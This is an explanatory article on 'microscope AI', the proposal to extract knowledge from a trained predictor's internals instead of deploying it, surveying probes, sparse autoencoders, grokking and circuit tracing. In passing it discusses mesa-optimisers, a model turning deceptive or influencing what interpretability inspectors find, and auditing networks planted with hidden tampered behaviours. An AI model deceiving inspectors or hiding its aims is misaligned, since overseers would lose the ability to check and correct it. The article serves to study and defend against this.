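# Microscope AI: learning from what models know instead of deploying them

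## What is microscope AI, and where did the idea come from?

Microscope AI is a proposal for using the knowledge inside a powerful AI model without deploying the model. Developers would train the model to predict a large body of data. Researchers would then study its internals to find out what it had learned, rather than ask it for advice or let it act, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea grew out of the work of Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, turned it into a definite proposal in 2019 and 2020.

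### Networks, representations and predictors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are learned in training rather than set by hand. Hubinger described this process in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020). Developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on an example. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly samples examples from the training data and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the loss tends to fall. When the task is prediction, the loss measures how far the network's guess is from the data. A language model, for instance, guesses the next word of a text, and the guess is compared with the word that actually comes next.

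Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They add that if an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, that suggests it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Microscope AI depends on this inference. One of their examples is protein structure. People cannot work out a protein's shape from its sequence unaided, so whatever a successful program has learned about this may well be new to biologists.

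A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, called activations, and the pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input. In the blog post *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) studied a simple network trained to tell apart the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images, each stored as 784 numbers. The network had one middle layer of a hundred neurons, units that each produce a single activation. Olah reduced both the raw images and the middle layer's activations to flat maps that place similar items close together. The different digits were tangled together on the map of raw images but much further apart on the map of activations. The network had learned to rearrange the data in a way that suited its task, without being told how.

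Language gives a richer case. A network that learns a task involving words typically turns each word into a list of a couple of hundred numbers, and words with similar meanings end up near one another. Differences between words carry meaning too. If v(x) stands for the list belonging to the word x, then roughly

v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king),

so that one direction in this space of numbers corresponds to gender. Researchers call a property that a network represents internally a feature, and features often take the form of such directions.

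Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. Early work on networks that classify images looked at single neurons. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes how neurons in the middle of one such network detected buttons, patches of cloth or buildings, and how the detectors grew more sophisticated from layer to layer.

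Microscope AI also depends on a distinction between predictors and agents. A predictor outputs a guess about data, while an agent chooses actions for their effects. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall is a predictor, and one that opens and closes the gates of a dam to keep a valley dry is an agent. These systems differ in what people use them for, but networks can also differ internally, which is harder to see. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger gives the example of a network that has learned to get through mazes. It may have learned rules of thumb for when to turn left or right, or it may look at the whole maze, search through the possible paths and take the best. Both methods could do equally well on the training mazes, so an observer who saw only the results could not tell them apart. Hubinger and his co-authors call the second kind of network a mesa-optimiser,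 meaning a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the objective it was trained on. Microscope AI calls for a model that does no such search.

### From telescope to microscope

Olah's 2015 post aimed to learn from networks as well as explain them. Olah argued that a network is so closely tied to its training data that understanding one means understanding the other, and compared this to using a telescope. Watching how a telescope magnifies the night sky teaches the observer something about telescopes, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars".

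The post has examples of learning about the network and of learning about the data. Olah mapped the representations inside a network that translated English sentences into French, and was surprised to find that the first word of the sentence dominated them. He learned about the data from a map of Wikipedia, made with a network trained to predict which words occur in a piece of text. A large share of the articles fell into a few broad regions (sports, music, films, species and science), with smaller clusters inside them for particular sports or for human proteins. Olah also took the gender direction in a set of word representations learned from Wikipedia and looked at which words lay furthest along it. Words about the military, leadership and sport were at the masculine end, and words about reproduction, romance and healthcare were at the feminine end. This was a finding about how people write,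 though Olah warned that it depended on the choice of texts and on the model.

These discoveries are modest. Olah was not sure that the Wikipedia map was very useful, and presented it as a proof of concept. He worried in the post that computers would come to handle kinds of data that people cannot grasp, and that people would leave whole domains to them, but he did not make a case about safety. He borrowed a remedy from the interface designer Bret Victor, who had observed that people cannot see cells or galaxies, so they build microscopes and telescopes that adapt the world to human senses. Olah suggested that machine learning, with the right interface, might do the same for data.

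Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen developed this side of the idea. Nielsen had already influenced Olah's post, and his article with Carter, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah founded to promote clear explanation in machine learning. The article contrasts two ideas of what computers are for. In the familiar one, people outsource thinking to the computer, treating it as an oracle that answers their questions. In the other, which Carter and Nielsen call cognitive transformation, the computer gives people new concepts and operations that they absorb into their own thinking.

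Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one character, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts managed with 40. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40-number descriptions of some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some fonts that are not bold, and adds a little of the difference to the description of the font in hand:

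z_new = z + α (mean z_bold − mean z_not bold),

where z is the font's description and α sets how much bolder it should become. Simply thickening every stroke would soon fill in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. The tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the space open and the letter legible. No programmer had written that rule. The network had inferred it from examples.

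Type designers already knew the rule, however, and it is visible in the tool's output, so nobody had to find it by examining the network's internals. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the principle was only implicit in the model, and wrote that it would be better to bring such principles to the surface in a form people could understand. They also mention a model of faces in which adding a smile made the face more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training images. What a person learns from a model's internals may therefore be a quirk of the data. Still, they hoped for more from stronger models, and asked whether a person exploring a network trained on paintings up to just before cubism might discover cubism. They judged this out of reach for the models of 2017 but a worthwhile aspiration.

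The safety argument came two years later, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work.) Hubinger based the post on his conversations with Olah, who by then led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, and stressed that it was an interpretation. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate, traced the idea to the thinking of Carter and Nielsen, and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata, another interpretability researcher.

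According to Hubinger, Olah complained that people worried about AI safety had simply accepted that somebody would build agents, despite the dangers. Nobody has to build them, and people could instead train a predictive model on a lot of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights to inform their own actions.

Olah liked to use Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from a system that answers questions. A user who types in a sentence may get an excellent translation but learns almost nothing about the language. A network that translates well must have absorbed a great deal about how both languages work, and a microscope would be an interface to that knowledge. The same network could be used to translate sentences or to help people understand language. This is the same contrast as the one between outsourcing and transformation, but here it also matters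 for safety, because anyone who relies on a system's answers has to trust it to give good ones.

### Hubinger's two steps

The version that people usually have in mind when they assess the proposal comes from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data one wants to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation.
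2. Use the tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

The 2019 post left room for acting on the model's insights "in some automated way", without a person in between, while the 2020 version covers only human decision-making. The 2020 version also makes the check for optimisation a formal part of the recipe. "Optimisation" here means the kind of search that the second maze network carries out. Gradient descent, which trains the model, is also an optimiser, but it acts on the model from outside.

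Hubinger later described the intended model in more detail, in a passage that *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces. The model should consist only of a world model and a predictor that does not reason about the effects of its predictions, and it should use concepts that humans can understand. The hope is that training will produce such a model because training is biased towards simplicity. If the simplest way for a large network to predict the data is straightforward prediction in human-like concepts, training should tend to find it. The inspections are mainly to confirm that it has, and to halt training if it has not.

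This plan uses interpretability both to check whether a model is dangerous and to extract knowledge from a safe one, so poor interpretability tools would undermine both. Hubinger was unsure that the check could work even in principle, and called performance competitiveness (whether the result would be as useful as the alternatives) perhaps the biggest question mark.

Other writers use the term more loosely. Sharkey and colleagues apply it to any use of interpretability to discover knowledge. In their version, researchers train a network on a data set, then look inside it for predictors that people had not noticed. They do not require that the model stay out of use. The AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* (2026), from a group at Georgia Tech, takes a similar approach. The lab traces the circuits (sets of connected features that together carry out a computation) in AI models of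 proteins to learn about the proteins. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has also spoken of building an "AI microscope", but there the term refers to interpretability tools for studying the AI model itself. Microscope AI proper uses the trained model, along with such tools, to study the world.

### Why it might be safe

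Olah and Hubinger's case for safety, laid out as an argument, runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system can cause harm of its own in two ways: by acting in the world, or by giving people outputs that it has selected for their effect on those people.
2. Nobody lets a microscope model act, and nobody relies on its outputs.
3. The model only predicts. It does not select its outputs, or what inspectors will find inside it, for the sake of any effect.
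4. People examine what the model has learned, judge it, and decide for themselves what to do.
5. Therefore the model has no way to cause harm of its own, and any remaining danger lies in what people do with the knowledge.

Keeping the model away from action is a policy that an organisation can adopt today, although it then has to stick to that policy while it holds something valuable that others might want to use or steal. The claim that the model only predicts is an empirical bet about what training produces. This claim matters even if nobody relies on the outputs, because the inspectors still take information out of the model, and a capable enough model with aims of its own might affect what they find. Hubinger raises the possibility that a model could begin to optimise and turn deceptive before the tools could detect it. Olah and Hubinger do have a reason to prefer predictors, since more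 agent-like set-ups seem much more prone to mesa-optimisation, according to a note in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

The fourth premise also depends on two conditions. People can judge what a model has learned only if their interpretation is faithful, meaning it matches the computation the model performs, and they can understand it. Olah expected interpretations to become harder to understand once models passed human level. Later sections examine these conditions and the claim that the model only predicts, and return to the dangers of a powerful model that nobody deploys.

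Even a sound argument for safety would not settle whether anyone would choose to build AI this way, and Olah was not enthusiastic about that prospect. Hubinger's 2019 post lists four ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance, and microscopes come last. The first is auditing, in which developers would inspect a model before deployment for signs that it had learned the wrong thing, and could throw it away and start again if they found any. The Clarity team practised with a game in which one researcher tampered with a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to work out the change from the network's internals without looking at its mistakes. Like auditing, the second and third ways are compatible with building agents. They are designing networks deliberately instead of by trial and error,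 and giving a model feedback on how it reaches its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

Olah largely agreed with the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had argued that agents will outcompete tools that merely inform. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, but he had not quite given up on them. He thought the machine learning field might turn away from agents and towards understanding its models. Failing that, if interpretability tools became very good and the leading AI coalition were far enough ahead of the next, that coalition could perhaps stay with microscopes for quite some time, possibly long enough to work out how to align agents.

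## How is knowledge read out of a trained network?

Researchers can read every parameter of a trained network, record every activation and rerun the network on any input as often as they like. This gives them an enormous quantity of numbers, and interpretability methods turn some of those numbers into statements that people can understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into observation, which leaves the network as it is, and intervention, which changes something inside it to see the effect. The difference matters for microscope AI because observation can show that a network contains a piece of information, but it usually takes an intervention to show that the network uses it.

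### Saliency, probes and interventions

Saliency methods estimate which parts of an input mattered for an output. Suppose the input is a photograph with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and the output y is the network's score for "fish". The simplest saliency score for pixel i is

Sᵢ = |∂y / ∂xᵢ|,

which measures how much y would change if that pixel changed slightly. Plotted over the photograph, the scores make a heat map. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them, and a heat map could expose this shortcut by lighting up around the hands. It would not show what the network computes from those pixels, since a finger detector and a skin-colour detector could produce the same map. The maps can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which some methods of this kind gave results that depended neither on the model nor on how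 the data arose.

A probe looks inside the network, for something that the researcher has named in advance. To find out whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations h at one layer, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from h. A linear probe has the form

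p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here p is the predicted probability that the subject is plural, w contains one weight for each activation, and w · h is the weighted sum of the activations. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations encode whether the subject is plural in a form that a weighted sum can recover, and w gives a direction along which to read it.

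The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from raw information in h. Even a linear probe detects only a correlation. The model may not use the direction w, or the probe may have detected something that merely accompanied plural subjects in the chosen sentences. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, which seriously limits its use for discovery.

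Interventions test whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes an activation partway through a run and compares the outputs. In ablation, the new value is zero or the activation's average over many inputs. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Each component also needs a separate run, and a large change can push the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use, where it may behave oddly.

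### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who has no particular concept in mind needs another way to divide the network into parts. Single neurons were the natural candidates, and some respond to one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

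The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more if they overlap, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Take two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

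d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the two activations are (1, 0). The readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and treating negative readings as zero recovers the right answer. When the first two features are both present, the activations add up to (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right features show up at half strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that are sparse, meaning rarely active. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since each helps represent more than one feature.

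If networks work like this, studying single neurons won't recover the features, and neither will older statistical methods, which can find at most as many directions as there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders therefore seemed necessary. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features could lie at right angles to one another and still not align with the neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now disputes that superposition caused the classic examples of polysemantic neurons.

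A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. From one layer's activations x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre,

and training makes this loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more than there are activations in x, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The matrix W_enc and the constants b_pre and b_enc convert activations into strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero so that a feature can be completely off. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds up the results and the constants b_pre to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between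 x and x̂. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. (Developers usually keep the directions at a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the strengths sparser, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.) In the example with three features, an autoencoder with a three-feature dictionary could describe the activations (−1/2, √3/2) with one number, the strength of the second feature.

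A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features, which researchers or other AI models label by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. Unlike a probe, it can find concepts that nobody had thought of. However, sparsity is only a proxy for intelligibility, and Sharkey and colleagues describe how training can make features sparser without making them easier to understand. A feature may split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. A general feature may also miss some cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because elephants have their own feature. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. Labels can also be misleading, because people can find a plausible theme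 in the top examples even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

A more basic limitation is that a sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, not the computation that produces them. Recovering the computation takes further work, and the clearest example of researchers doing so in full comes from a very small network.

### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It had a single layer, made up of an attention part, which moves information between positions in the input, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 neurons that works on each position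 separately. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. It had evidently learned a general method of adding, but its answers alone did not reveal the method, which turned out to have three steps.

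**Representing the numbers as waves.** The network converts one input, a, into the pairs cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The cosine and sine rise and fall in waves as a increases. For any one k, the pair gives a point on a circle, so the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced around it like hours on a clock. The network converts the other input, b, in the same way.

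**Combining them.** The attention part and the neurons multiply these waves together, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

This amounts to turning the clock hand by a and then by b. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder.

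**Reading off the answer.** For every candidate answer c, the last part of the network computes

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

and adds up the results for the five values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One wave would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by only a tiny margin. For 100 + 50, the wave with k = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998. With the other four waves, different wrong answers score close to 1. If all five waves count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

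Nanda and colleagues got their first clue from the activations, which rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six frequencies were of any size where the network first encodes its inputs, and that five of these mattered later on. They then checked whether the identities held inside the network. Along the direction that should carry cos(w₁₄(a + b)), the neurons' combined activity was close to

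44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b),

with nearly equal coefficients and a minus sign, just as the identity requires. There are ten such directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the predicted waves accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation along each of them.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, and the results show that their explanation is faithful, not merely plausible. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, whereas removing everything except those frequencies cut its loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

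The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network built its general method well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. That accuracy alone would not have revealed the earlier progress. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

This is a small but complete example of microscope AI. A network learned to predict, nobody put its outputs to practical use, and people learned from it a method that they had not programmed. Sharkey and colleagues note that a person might solve such sums by simple carrying, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect. But the right answers and the trigonometry were already known, so the work tested the approach without adding to mathematics. It also took a great deal of manual work, even though the network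 was tiny and had only one task.

The algorithm found in this network is one way of adding, and other networks may use another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the task by an algorithm that does not rely on these identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities again in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to group operations, which are ways of combining objects that include modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues cite it among the cases where later studies of the same phenomenon reached different interpretations.

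### Attribution graphs for larger models

A language model performs many tasks and has too many neurons to plot by hand, so researchers build a more readable approximation of it. The usual building block is the transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied to this problem. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, but it reproduces an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it takes in. Because it replaces the MLP's step in the computation, researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in a later one.

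Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million features. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. For a single prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs and add back whatever error remains, so that the stand-in gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
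2. Hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at the values they had in the original run. With these and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up.
3. Calculate the effect of each active feature s on each later feature t as A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where aₛ is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The sum of these effects, together with those of the input words and the leftover errors, determines whether t becomes active.
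4. Discard the features and connections that barely influence the output, then group and label what is left.
5. Suppress or amplify some of the groups in the original model, and check that the later features and the output change as predicted.

The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. One of them covers the ordinary addition 36 + 59. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5. Separate paths track the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for sums of about 92. Together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Keeping track of the last digit is addition modulo 10, so this part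 somewhat resembles the small network's clocks. Other features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, have no neat description in terms of waves.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a large gap in the explanation. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread site extends the graphs to cover attention, though many questions about it remain open.

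The stand-in may also produce the right output through steps that the original model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step effects, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this in their own graphs, which didn't show a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another. This is a bad error for a microscope, because the intermediate steps may be what people want to learn.

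One way to reduce the risk is to do without the stand-in's learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They measured how faithful a circuit C was by the ratio

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The test was whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. M is the intact model, m(C) is the preference when every neuron outside the circuit takes its average value, and m(∅) is the preference when all the neurons do. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all the preference. The finding weakens the case that researchers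 need a learned dictionary to trace a circuit, although subject-verb agreement is an easy task.

The technique has spread to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, where influence shifts from the text part of the network to the image part during generation.

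### From features to usable knowledge

If a microscope model trained on medical records yielded ten thousand accurately labelled features, a doctor could do little with the labels alone. The useful knowledge is how the features relate, which ones cause others, and under what conditions.

A label alone is not enough to tell what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to "green" and promoted words for green, but only one affected the answer. When researchers suppressed it, the model said "red". The other fed into features for hex codes, the strings of characters that specify colours in web pages, and mattered only when the question was about the code for green. The two features could be distinguished by their connections to later features. The researchers then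 gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and had it rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 from examples of what activated the features and 0.381 when it also had their connections, which is better but still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

Researchers have found relations in simple cases. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama that link a city to its state when the model is working out the state's capital, and they could change the answer by altering those neurons. But an attribution graph describes one prompt, and a piece of knowledge should hold across many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They found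 some general connections in arithmetic, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. Outside such narrow areas, they mostly found the general connections hard to interpret. Conditions are even harder to find when they depend on something being absent. Familiar names switch off Claude's "can't answer" features, and a graph of active features omits these inactive ones unless a researcher already suspects that they matter.

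Causes in the network also differ from causes in the world. If suppressing a feature for some symptom changes the medical model's forecast, the model relies on that feature. This doesn't show that treating the symptom would help the patient, because the model may use the symptom only as a sign of something else. Finding out whether treatment would help takes evidence from outside the network, such as a clinical trial.

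## How much of a large model can be understood today?

Researchers have explained one tiny network almost completely and have traced parts of far larger ones. In October 2026, estimates of how much of a large language model researchers could understand ranged from about 90% to less than 0.01%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement over what counts as understanding, and microscope AI requires understanding that meets a demanding standard.

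### What microscope AI requires

Reading a whole body of knowledge out of a model takes four things:

1. Coverage of most of the model, because nobody knows in advance where the valuable knowledge lies.
2. Faithful explanations, because people could mistake a plausible but wrong account of the model for a discovery about the world.
3. An account of how features combine, because a list of concepts contains no laws, causes or conditions.
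4. A way to tell new knowledge from old.

Sharkey and colleagues count microscope AI among the open problems in applying interpretability, and they make finding new knowledge part of the goal, a requirement that is easy to overlook. A model trained on the internet has mostly learned things that people wrote down, and anything new would be scattered among them. Recovering a familiar fact from the model tests the interpretability method but doesn't yet teach people anything new.

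A biologist who wants one new fact about proteins needs a faithful explanation of only the relevant part of a protein model. Hubinger's proposal requires understanding more of the model, since the microscope is supposed to replace the advice of a powerful AI system. Its first step, verifying that the model performs no optimisation, also requires examining nearly all of the model, because a search process could be in any part left unexamined.

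Olah has suggested that fully understanding a network might mean decompiling it, much as a programmer turns machine code back into readable source code, and that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel has roughly 40 million lines. Probably nobody understands all of it, but its many maintainers understand it between them. If networks are similar, a community could understand a large one even if no individual could. But networks may be harder to understand than the kernel, because programmers write and divide up the kernel so that other programmers can read it, whereas gradient descent only adjusts a network to lower its loss.

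Auditing can succeed with much less understanding. If an inspector finds one hidden and dangerous behaviour, the developers have reason to hold the model back, whatever else it contains. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, whose team explained the modular addition network and who now works at Google DeepMind. Nanda has high hopes of using interpretability to prove that a model is misaligned, but thinks a search that finds nothing "tells us little".

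An auditor may also know where to start. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models given extra training to create hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find what the extra training had added. Someone using a model as a microscope has no such earlier copy to compare it with, because anything the model has learned could be of interest.

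### What learned dictionaries leave out

Until recently, sparse autoencoders were the main hope for understanding much of a large model. These are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. One way to test how faithful they are is to put the rewritten activations back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this substitution at a single layer usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

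Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage as a simple difference in loss. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in a model's loss take far more computing power than the first. An autoencoder might therefore miss half or even nine tenths of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Tracing a circuit makes the problem worse because it requires autoencoders at several layers, and their errors can add up. Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult, and guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

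The transcoders behind attribution graphs have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to build a replacement for a smaller research model. Without adding back the transcoders' errors, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Adding the errors back restores the match, but the errors are the part of the original model's computation that the transcoders leave unexplained.

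In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ways to detect harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did better than probes built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder had lost some useful information. This test is somewhat unfair to a tool for discovery, because the team already knew what to look for. Still, if an autoencoder loses information about a well-known concept, a microscope that relies on it could easily miss an unknown one.

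The team later changed its goals as well as its tools. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. That may be sensible for a safety team, but Olah's picture requires ambitious reverse-engineering.

Features can also look meaningful without reflecting anything a model has learned. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got features that scored well on common measures of interpretability. Some of the apparent order must therefore come from the input text. An inspector needs to compare a finding with what the same method finds in an untrained model.

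### Cammarata's reversal

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish the view that neurons are tangled, argued in an essay that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the nearly 26,000-word essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

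Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If so, the neuron always detected a single feature, and the people who inspected it described that feature badly.

Cammarata also withdrew an interpretation from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which introduced superposition through a circuit in InceptionV1. In that circuit, a feature for cars appeared to spread across a set of neurons for dogs. *Zoom In* took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in neurons that also had other uses, and that later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that spreads out a feature and then recovers it. Without a later neuron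 that reads the combination, the pattern doesn't support the storage interpretation.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture and weak tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in the large versions picked out particular kinds of car. This suggests that lack of room doesn't force networks to combine unrelated concepts in one neuron, since the small versions would then have done so the most.

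This is good evidence about the retrained network, but weaker evidence that dictionaries have nothing to add. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the set researchers already knew. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

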